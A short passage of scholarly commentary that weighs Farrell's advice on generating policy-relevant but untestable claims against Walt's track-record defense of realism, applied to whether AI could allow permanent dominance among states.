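Farrell suggests that scholars should instead generate many largely untestable and incompatible claims to inform policy, and check only that these aren't obviously wrong or self-contradictory. That seems too permissive for some questions about AI, because we could observe a company defying its government or a government choosing to fall behind. But his advice fits the question of permanent dominance rather well, and it exposes a weakness in Walt's main reason for trusting realism, its track record. Realists built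 that record by explaining how states behave under anarchy, so it is much weaker evidence that anarchy will last.
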